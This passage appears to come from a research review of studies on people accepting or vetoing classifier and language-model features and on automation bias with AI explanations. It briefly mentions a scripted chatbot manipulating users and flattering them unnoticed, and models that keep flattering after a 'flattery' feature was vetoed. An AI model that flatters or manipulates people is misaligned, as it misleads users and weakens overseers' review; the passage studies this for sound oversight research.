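| Abusive language: false-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive language: false-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Abusive language: macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the vote disabled about 11 of the 30 features. This reduced the false-positive gap by a third and the false-negative gap by more than half, with little loss of performance. On abusive language, the vote disabled 12 features and increased the false-positive gap by about 30%. Bias also increased when the researchers tested the same classifiers on comments from Wikipedia.

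Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that many of the features the workers had kept combined abuse with gender. One responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible". Workers correctly answered that its word cloud suggested abuse, but they weren't asked whether the feature might also respond to "girls" in harmless posts.

This explains why bias remained, but not why it grew. A plausible reason is that the mixed features gained influence when the researchers removed 12 others and retrained the final layer on the same biased data. The paper does not report a test of this.

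The researchers next had one annotator go through the clouds and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained gender words, whatever else they contained. This stricter rule removed 12 features from the biography classifier and 18 from the abuse classifier. It reduced bias further on the biographies and mostly reversed the harm on abusive language, where the false-positive gap ended slightly below its original value, though the difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. Macro F1 fell by four points because the discarded features had also helped to detect real abuse.

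A lay person could probably apply the stricter rule, since it only requires looking for gender words. But somebody first had to know that gender was the problem. A veto screen is supposed to reveal problems nobody has named yet, and no equivalent rule exists for those.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that a feature which detects several patterns is hard to veto, and suggest combining their method with networks that keep patterns apart. SAEs are an attempt to do that, and might help when one feature happens to respond to both insults and female names. They would help less with a feature for insults aimed at women, because that is a single concept, which a classifier needs for some texts and can misuse on others.

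### Vetoes that helped on new data

Workers also improved classifiers that had learned the quirks of one dataset. The names of frequent contributors, such as Keith and Schneider, predicted whether a post came from an atheism or a Christianity online discussion group. The workers' votes disabled about 14 of 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on further posts from the same groups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two subjects, where the names were useless.

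A developer who had tested only on more posts from the same groups would have concluded that the vetoes were a mistake.

The benefit was much smaller when the data had no such obvious quirks. For a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews, workers' votes disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear when parents praise a purchase. The classifier's macro F1 on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

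These experiments on bias and new data lack a useful comparison with classifiers that lost the same number of features at random, so some of the improvement might come simply from having fewer features. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the restaurant experiment it mattered a great deal which ten features the researchers disabled.

### Sorting image features into core and spurious

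In a larger project, *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers directly whether a feature belonged to the thing a classifier was meant to recognise. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five neurons of an image classifier that contributed most to predicting the class.

Five workers judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps marking the responsible area, and versions of the images that software had altered to activate the neuron more strongly. They also saw a definition of the class and sample photographs. The workers decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or background. They also gave a reason for their answer and rated their confidence. The feature counted as core if a majority chose the main object,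 and as spurious if a majority chose either of the other answers.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, including all five for the class "seat belt". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes, which gave 4,370 core and 630 spurious features.

The workers judged each feature for one class at a time. One neuron that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for skis, marmots and the alpine ibex, but core for volcanoes and valleys. Vetoing it for every class would have hurt performance on the last two. Bhalla and colleagues had the same problem with refusals.

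Singla and colleagues report validation rates of 96.5% for core features and 86.8% for spurious ones. These rates come from a separate task, in which workers looked at 15 of the 260 images in a class that most activated a neuron and said whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing throughout. They therefore measure how often neurons kept responding to one visual attribute beyond the handful of images in the original task, not the accuracy of the workers' verdicts. Spurious features failed this check almost four times as often as core ones. If the same is true of language-model features, a few examples will be least representative for the features people most want to veto.

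No experiment checked the verdicts, and the definition of "spurious" is debatable. A flame counts as spurious because it is not part of a matchstick, but a bright flame can hide the matchstick, and then it is the best evidence in the picture that a matchstick is there.

Singla and colleagues then used the labels in training. For each image, they combined the heatmaps of the core features into a mask. They added random noise outside the mask in some training batches and penalised the model for being sensitive to the area outside it. Core accuracy, which is accuracy on images with noise outside the core regions, rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on normal images stayed about the same.

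This shows that thousands of crowd judgements can change what a model relies on without hurting its ordinary performance. It is weak evidence that the judgements were right, because the test used the same workers' labels as the training and similar noise. The method also used acceptances instead of vetoes, so anything outside the accepted regions lost influence, including parts of the image that no worker had considered.

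Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals such as gender or race, which a heatmap cannot locate in one part of an image. A patronising tone is similarly hard to locate in a text.

### Choosing words while watching a score

So far, nobody had shown the workers how their choices affected the model. An earlier study suggests that such feedback would not help. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied people choosing which words a classifier should use to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

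The researchers first asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to each judge 56 words as relevant or irrelevant. For every word, the workers saw ten short excerpts from reviews and two scores, which supposedly predicted how well a model would do with and without the word. The researchers had made up the scores so that some agreed with common sense and others contradicted it. "Awful" had a score of 97 if included and 51 if excluded. "Amazing" had 52 and 94, which implied that the model would do far better without it.

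A statistical model of the workers' choices separates the two influences:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.30 + 1.06 S + 3.46 P − 0.62 S × P

With both measures on comparable scales, the workers gave about three times as much weight to how emotionally charged a word was, according to a standard dictionary, as to the score's advantage for including it. Their choices depended mostly on their prior beliefs about language, although the scores had some influence. The workers took longer to answer when the two conflicted.

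Wu and colleagues then repeated the task with a real model and 25 people who had taken machine-learning courses or built models. The weights were almost the same as before, at 1.10 for the score and 3.27 for emotional charge. The practitioners removed 28 of the 56 words on average, including 14 that should have been removed according to the scores. About 26 words should have been removed by that standard, so practitioners who ignored the scores would have removed about 13 of them by chance.

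After each removal, the model was retrained on 400 reviews, and the practitioners saw its new F1 on another 100. By the end, this score had risen from 0.767 to 0.807, but F1 on 2,500 reviews not used for the feedback had fallen from 0.774 to 0.763. The paper reports that the fall was not statistically significant, although the average and spread it gives would normally imply a fairly clear decline. Either way, the practitioners did not improve the model on average, and the researchers could not find what distinguished the few who did.

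The gap between the two scores is a case of overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of a particular sample. In this study, including or excluding a word typically changed the displayed score by 0.04 or 0.05, which corresponds to roughly four or five of the 100 reviews. Removing a word might correct four of them by luck without helping on other reviews. Someone who makes 56 such choices can accumulate many of these lucky gains, which appear as improvement in the displayed score.

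The practitioners' choices could also do little to improve the model. Software had picked the 56 words because they were the most informative, and more than 6,000 other words and phrases stayed in the model whatever the practitioners decided.

Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, algorithms and ways of choosing features to see whether the result depended on this set-up. On average, models did not improve when choices followed the scores, prior beliefs or a combination of the two. Choosing features helped slightly with samples of 500 texts and did slight harm with samples of 5,000. Even with the smaller samples, the resulting models were worse than those with more data.

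Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argue that their method avoids these pitfalls because people judge the model's learned features "with respect to the big picture of the model", rather than its individual predictions. This argument has some merit, since their workers were not trying to improve a score and each word cloud summarised the whole training set. But the paper does not compare the two approaches, and each question still concerned a single feature. The result on abusive language looks very much like a local decision pitfall, because each vote was reasonable but the votes together made the model more biased.

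### Counting the same evidence twice

Overfitting can also occur when people see only the model's current estimates. If a model has learned from its data that a word is probably important, and a person agrees partly because they saw that estimate, a system that treats the person's answer as independent evidence counts the same data twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, measured this effect and found a way to correct for it. Their 48 participants, all university students or researchers, used sliders to say how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant for predicting the star ratings of kitchen products. The sliders all started at zero for one group and at the model's estimates for the other, whose members knew this.

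The correction assumes that people combine the model's estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' rule. Dividing the odds in the person's answer by the odds they were shown leaves the person's own contribution:

new evidence = [u / (1 − u)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)]

Here m is the model's estimate and u is the person's answer. For "best", the model's estimate was 0.89 and the average answer was 0.90, a ratio of 1.1, so the participants added almost nothing. For "heavy", the figures were 0.20 and 0.36, a ratio of 2.25. These answers gave the model a reason to treat "heavy" as more relevant, even though 0.36 on its own suggests that people thought the word was probably irrelevant.

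Without human input, the model's mean squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Answers from the group that had not seen the estimates reduced it to 1.749, and answers from the group that had seen them reduced it to 1.744. Correcting the second group's answers reduced the error further, to 1.705. The correction helped for all 22 participants whose answers it adjusted, even though ten of them said they had not paid much attention to the estimates.

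These people improved the model, unlike the practitioners who chose words for film reviews. One likely reason is that the model had only 500 reviews from which to learn about 824 keywords. The people also answered with probabilities, which a model can weigh against the data, whereas the practitioners removed words permanently.

A ranked veto screen can lead to the same double counting. Reviewers can see from a concept's place near the top that the data strongly favour it. If a reviewer accepts it partly for that reason, the developer may record a human confirmation that reflects very little judgement. Daee and colleagues could correct for this because they knew exactly which number each person had seen. Nobody has worked out an equivalent correction for yes-or-no decisions on a ranked list.

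### Useful features that look wrong

People tend to choose features whose meaning fits the category. In *End-User Feature Labeling* (2011), Wong, Oberst and colleagues gave 24 messages from four discussion groups to 43 people with no background in machine learning. The participants had 12 minutes to highlight any text they thought would help a classifier recognise each group. Their choices improved the classifier on average, though not for every participant, and the result depended on the algorithm. Words selected by a program with access to the whole dataset improved it more.

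For the medical group, the program's top choice was "writes", which no participant picked. The word has nothing to do with medicine and probably came from the lines that introduce quotations in replies, so it would be no use outside such discussion groups. By preferring meaningful words, the participants may have kept a spurious feature out of the classifier, although the study scored this as a missed opportunity.

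The same preference leads people to reject features that are useful for reasons they can't see. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines such features in Amazon reviews. "Problems" predicts a positive review because customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". In reviews of car parts, "fit" predicts a negative one because customers rarely mention the fit unless it is bad.

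Each of the study's 300 participants judged four words that the researchers had selected because they were predictive but looked unintuitive. They decided whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes, since removing any of these words made the classifier significantly worse.

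Participants who saw only the word got the direction right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They got the direction right and also said the system should use the word only 25% of the time. If their answers had been used as vetoes, they would have removed many useful features. The words were deliberately difficult, so the rate does not apply to features in general.

Other groups saw more evidence, such as a chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. The chart helped people answer correctly, but they did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or with typical phrases such as "5 minutes to install". Average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale in every group, so it did not indicate which displays helped.

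In a separate part of the study, a language model guessed which sentiment each of 600 words suggests, and its guesses correlated at 0.91 with the participants' expectations. A developer could use such guesses to flag in advance the features that people are likely to misjudge, and show more evidence for those.

Spurious features and useful but unintuitive ones can look alike to people deciding which features to veto. "Schneider" seems irrelevant to atheism, and "problems" seems irrelevant to satisfaction with a product. But vetoing "Schneider" improves a classifier on new data, while vetoing "problems" makes it worse. People can't distinguish these cases by intuition, only with more data.

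### What the better results had in common

The word-cloud experiments and the film-review study disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Wu and colleagues tested their models on more reviews of the same kind as the training data. A learning algorithm is already good at finding what predicts the labels of such reviews, so a person has little to add. The vetoes in the atheism experiment also lowered macro F1 on posts from the same groups as the training data, but they succeeded when the test data lacked the quirk that people had removed.

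Vetoes are meant for the second situation. A developer who removes a preference for flattery should expect the model to fit the preference data slightly worse, so the evidence that people cannot improve ordinary accuracy is not a strong argument against vetoes. It does mean that developers should not let reviewers base their choices on a score computed on the same kind of data.

Workers also did better when the question was about something they could see. They could tell from the picture whether a highlighted patch was part of a bee or the background, but whether a word would help a classifier depended on thousands of texts they hadn't read. Even a question that workers can answer can be the wrong one to ask, as it was when they correctly called "these girls are terrible" abusive.

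The number of features probably matters too, because a person who sees a few features out of thousands may get a poor idea of the whole model. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) compared an image classifier whose final layer used 2,048 features for every class with a simplified version that used only 20 to 30 per class and was about two percentage points less accurate. Mechanical Turk workers saw five of the features used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and guessed which of three images the model would most strongly assign to that class. They were right 63% of the time for the simplified version and 36% for the original, compared with 33% for random guessing.

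People learned almost nothing about what the original image classifier would do from seeing five of its features. The word-cloud classifiers had only 30 features each, so workers could review all of them. Movva and colleagues used 32 for each preference dataset. Showing people the top few dozen of many thousands of features is closer to the case of the original image classifier, unless those few dozen account for most of what training will change.

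The same paper shows why people also need to know whether a feature raises or lowers a model's score. An earlier project had tried to stop a toxicity classifier from treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of abuse. The simplified version of the corrected classifier treated them as signs of harmlessness instead, so adding "christianity" to a toxic comment could lower its score enough for the comment to pass as non-toxic. A description such as "mentions of religious groups" would fit the feature equally well before and after the correction.

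These comparisons are only suggestive, because the studies differ in their tasks, participants and models. The clearest comparison is between the biography and abusive-language tasks, which used the same type of network, the same question and the same voting rule. The vote helped on one task and hurt on the other, and the workers had no way to tell whether their votes were helping.

### The experiment that is missing

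The people in these studies chose features by looking at words, phrases or images, most of them taken directly from the data. None of them worked from machine-written descriptions, and it is hard to say whether descriptions would make the task easier. A word cloud displays "girls" beside "terrible", and a careful reader can notice the mixture. An explainer told to give one short interpretation might write only "insults", which would hide the mixture. But a description can name a pattern that no single word reveals, such as a polite refusal, and a word cloud would be nearly useless for that.

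As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which lay people accept or veto automatically described features of a language model and a developer then trains the model on their choices. One could exist under another name, since researchers have called similar work debugging, feature selection and feature labelling. Recent studies come close. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students explored SAE features with a visual tool, but all had taken part in language-model research, and the study evaluated the tool, not a model trained on their choices. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a language model, rather than people, sorted feature descriptions into seven categories such as code, formatting and the assistant's persona.

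The experiment would not require any new technique. Several groups could judge the same features, some from descriptions alone and others from descriptions with examples, and the developer could train one model on each group's choices. For comparison, the developer could train two more models, one with the same number of vetoes chosen at random and one with vetoes chosen by a language model. The traits that Bhalla and colleagues planted in their training data, such as overconfidence and mentions of goblins, would work well because the researchers would know in advance which features people should veto. They could then tell a wrong choice from a correct veto that training failed to carry out.

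## When explanations make people accept wrong advice

No published experiment has measured how readily people believe a wrong feature description. But researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use other advice from software, and participants often accept wrong advice. Researchers call this overreliance. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or one's own checking.

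*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person acts on automated output that is wrong. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

A reviewer on a veto screen makes a commission error by vetoing a useful feature because its description sounds bad, such as vetoing the business-competition feature after reading only "war". A reviewer makes an omission error by accepting a harmful feature because its description sounds harmless, as with the "isolation and individualism" feature that promotes cruel words. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because a wrongly accepted feature is one of many that nobody objected to, whereas a colleague can recheck the short list of vetoes.

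How often reviewers make each error probably depends on what happens when they do nothing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces a standard ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion only if a person approves it. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If training uses every feature that nobody has vetoed, a hurried reviewer makes omission errors by skipping features. If every feature needs approval, skipping them deprives the model of useful ones.

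In most of the experiments, an AI recommends an answer and sometimes explains it, and the person accepts or rejects the recommendation. The feature description in a veto screen contains no recommendation. The reviewer takes it as a statement of fact and then decides what the model should learn. The experiments are therefore more relevant to whether reviewers will notice a wrong description than to whether they will judge the concept well.

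### Explanations for wrong answers

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they reviewed was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation they don't understand.

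Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

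The AI's advice helped, but none of the explanations in any of the three tasks significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's recommendation and confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the recommendation and confidence they were right 89% of the time, and with an explanation of the recommended answer as well, 88%.

The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the review tasks, the AI was right on 42 questions and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 would cancel out a loss of more than five points on the eight. The same could happen with a veto screen. If 20 of 200 features are harmful, a one-point gain on the harmless features would cancel out a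 nine-point loss on the harmful ones.

One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases in the reviews by hand, but people did no better with these than with the automatic highlights. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants still rated the AI's help as useful when it came with the hand-picked phrases, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A developer who asks reviewers whether they find the descriptions helpful would therefore learn little about whether the descriptions improve their decisions.

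One exception was the book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so participants learned to distrust it. Among the participants whose comments they analysed, about 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI on the reviews, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

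They could learn this because the software showed them after every answer whether they were right. A reviewer on a veto screen gets no such feedback. A wrong description looks just like the correct ones around it, and the consequences of a wrong decision appear only after training, if anyone notices them.

Many people also seem to use explanations for purposes other than checking. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the explanations, 9% said to read faster and only 5% said to check the AI's reasoning. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) saw a similar pattern in a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but people finished sooner with them.

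One possible reason is that people rarely think through each piece of advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos propose that people form general rules about when to follow the AI. On a veto screen, a reviewer who found the first 20 descriptions sensible might decide that the descriptions are reliable and stop questioning them. The reviewer could judge each description only by whether it seemed sensible, and "coding" does seem a sensible description of the Dart feature.

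### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer. An explanation should help only when it makes checking much easier.

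Five studies tested this with 731 crowd workers, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route through the maze as an explanation, either highlighted on the picture or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Easy mazes had 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

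The table gives the main estimates. A positive number means people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The estimates are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentages. Under that model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

| Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route against no explanation, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
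| Highlighted route against no explanation, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route against no explanation, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route against written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route against written directions, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze against 1 cent, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

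Highlighting the route had a clear benefit on the hard mazes, and a later study in the series repeated this result. A maze of 2,500 squares takes a long time to solve, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is quick. The evidence that highlighting does not help on easier mazes is weaker, because both intervals for those mazes are wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one on hard mazes.

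The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people who read the directions relied on wrong suggestions as much as people who saw no explanation. The difference in reliance between the two formats is good evidence for the argument about effort, because only the amount of work needed to check the suggestions had changed.

Two further results support this. When the researchers made the AI's mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, participants could solve mazes with an explanation for less pay or without one for more pay. They gave up more pay for the highlighted route than for written directions, and they gave up more for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones.

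The puzzles were low-stakes, and some participants enjoyed them. Every wrong answer also came with a visible flaw in its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are rarely this revealing, and that many describe what influenced an AI without showing whether its answer is correct.

### The cost of checking a feature description

Nobody has tested this account on feature descriptions, so this is an inference from a different task, but it suggests that people are likely to accept wrong descriptions because they are hard to check. A person can compare a highlighted route with the maze on the same screen. To check a phrase such as "discussion of travel", they need to look elsewhere, at texts that activate the feature, similar texts that do not, and what the model writes when someone amplifies or removes the feature.

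Checking a description therefore takes almost as much work as writing one. Both require a reviewer to look at examples from the feature's whole range and test its effects, and the description saves them only the last step of putting the pattern into words. In situations like this, Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to accept the output without checking it.

The choice can be written as a simple rule. A reviewer who cares only about their own costs and benefits will check a description if:

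q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the description is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the fault, L is what a wrong decision would cost the reviewer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 18% of descriptions are wrong about activity, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's manual check suggests, and that two minutes of checking would reveal half the faults. At $12 an hour, the rate in most of the maze studies, two minutes cost 40 cents. Checking is then worthwhile only if a wrong decision would cost the reviewer more than $4.44.

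A crowd worker on flat pay loses nothing by being wrong. A reviewer's mistake may harm the developer a great deal, but it will affect the reviewer only if someone traces a fault in the finished model back to that decision. Spending two minutes on each of 200 features would also take six hours and 40 minutes, compared with 33 minutes at ten seconds each.

Some checks can be quick. If the software shows whether a feature responds to text the reviewer types in, one line of Python is enough to cast doubt on "coding" as a description of the Dart feature. A reviewer can also save effort by checking only the descriptions that matter most. Someone about to veto a feature, for instance, has reason to look at a few examples first, which may show that the feature is useful.

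Reviewers who check only suspicious descriptions would catch commission errors much more often than omission errors, because they would pass over any harmful feature whose description seems harmless. To catch these features, reviewers also need to check some descriptions that seem fine, chosen either at random or because some other measurement suggests a problem.

People can also read examples without noticing what is wrong with them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people completed tasks with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, and 80% never flagged a manipulative turn. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns. A reviewer reading examples from a flattery feature has a better chance of noticing the flattery, since all the examples share that fault, but flattery is evidently easy to mistake for ordinary helpfulness.

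### Feedback for a model in training

Accepting or vetoing a feature is more like labelling data than solving a maze, because the person's answers shape what the model learns. Research on active learning is therefore especially relevant. In active learning, a person labels examples selected because the model would learn most from them. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) describes an experiment in which the person also saw an explanation of the model's prediction for each example, so that they could see and correct its reasoning.

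The explanations helped people adjust their trust in the model and led them to give richer feedback than labels alone. But they also increased mental workload and had an anchoring effect, moving people's answers towards the judgement the model had already shown them. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a thesis that includes the same experiment, adds that people's reactions to the explanations depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy demanding thought, so any average would hide differences between reviewers.

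Anchoring does more damage in training than in ordinary advice. Accepting a wrong recommendation about one hotel review affects only that decision, but confirming a model's mistaken label turns the mistake into training data, and the model may then repeat it more confidently. The risk is probably greatest early in training, when the model's judgements are least reliable and independent answers matter most. The keyword experiment by Daee and colleagues showed one form of this problem.

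The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, so the layout of a screen can also bias people's answers. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions.

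A veto screen could easily have the same imbalance. If accepting a feature takes one click but vetoing it requires a written reason, reviewers will probably accept more features regardless of the descriptions' content. Requiring a reason for both would remove the imbalance but slow the review.

Suggestions can even change what people want. The safety report cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions shifted towards the views it suggested. This matters especially for lay reviewers, whom developers consult to learn their preferences. The description "overly cautious refusals", for example, includes a judgement that the refusals are excessive. A reviewer may adopt that judgement without having read any of the refusals, and the developer would then record it as the public's opinion.

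### Experts and crowd workers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people could tell good AI advice from bad. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. There are good reasons to expect experts to do better, and some evidence that they do.

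Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall. The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice from the AI. The rate was about 7%, within the 6–11% reported in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make such cases more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next and no group repeated the task without the AI.

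The researchers also examined anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

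That can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, and in many other studies people give advice too little weight, about 0.3. Anchoring becomes harmful when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. A veto screen has a more basic problem, because a reviewer who reads the description first has no initial estimate to weigh against it.

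Experience gave pathologists some protection against wrong advice. Those with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. This is likely because experts can often decide from the raw data, which Ziadeh and Knoche's survey gives as the reason they depend less on explanations of individual recommendations. A pathologist, for example, can look at the tissue and see that the AI's number is wrong.

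This protection may not apply to feature descriptions. A doctor who reads "mentions of asthma history" can judge better than a crowd worker whether the concept should affect a diagnosis. But the doctor has no experience with SAE activations, and cannot tell from medical knowledge whether the feature responds only to asthma or to any mention of a patient's past.

Studies differ on whether experts are less susceptible to automation bias, and even on whether the bias is common. In Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, many studies reported that people followed AI recommendations over their own judgement, while others found little or no sign of this. Results differed even among studies in which experts had the same kind of choice, to accept or reject a single recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the disagreement to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the intended users.

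Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude in the safety report that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since early 2025. They add that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A rate measured in pathology or with hotel reviews is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a veto screen.

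### What people add to an AI's judgement

Overreliance would matter less if people usually improved on the software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether they do, using a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 106 experiments. The same researchers repeated the analysis with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), where AI agents searched for the studies and extracted results from 420 papers. Both papers report Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples.

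| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If the results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen result from people with AI beats one from people alone about 65% of the time. A g of −0.35 means that the better of the person and the AI, working alone, beats the combination about 60% of the time. People with AI therefore tend to do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better at the task.

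*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis considered only studies from 2022 and 2023. But it returned in the larger set of newer studies. The results also differ greatly between experiments, and the 2026 estimate of the loss uses only a small share of them because most did not test the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

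Whether people and an AI do better together than alone depends largely on which of them is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

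Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. Crowd workers also gained less from AI than other participants did. Both 2026 results are exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in many other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, and it was largest where the AI was better at the task than they were. Explanations could help there just by persuading people to agree with the AI, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues had identified in the early studies. The 2026 result is therefore compatible with explanations making wrong advice more persuasive.

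The most encouraging result for veto screens is the 2026 analysis's finding that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. A veto screen is meant to divide the work, with software finding and describing the features and people judging what the model should learn. That judgment is about values, so a more accurate AI cannot settle it for them.

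Somebody has to be responsible for checking that the descriptions are true, because an automatic score is only a partial check. If the reviewer assumes the software has checked them, and the developer assumes the reviewer would notice a bad one, nobody checks them.

People can also overtrust a system because they believe its output reflects their own input, which Ziadeh and Knoche describe as a customisation bias. Someone who has vetoed "flattery" may be slower to notice that the finished model still flatters, as Bhalla and colleagues' models did in answers about physics.

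## Interfaces that help people judge a description

If reviewers accept wrong descriptions because checking takes too much effort, an interface can either make them put in the effort or reduce the effort needed. Researchers have tried both, mostly with advice about things other than features.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with 199 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

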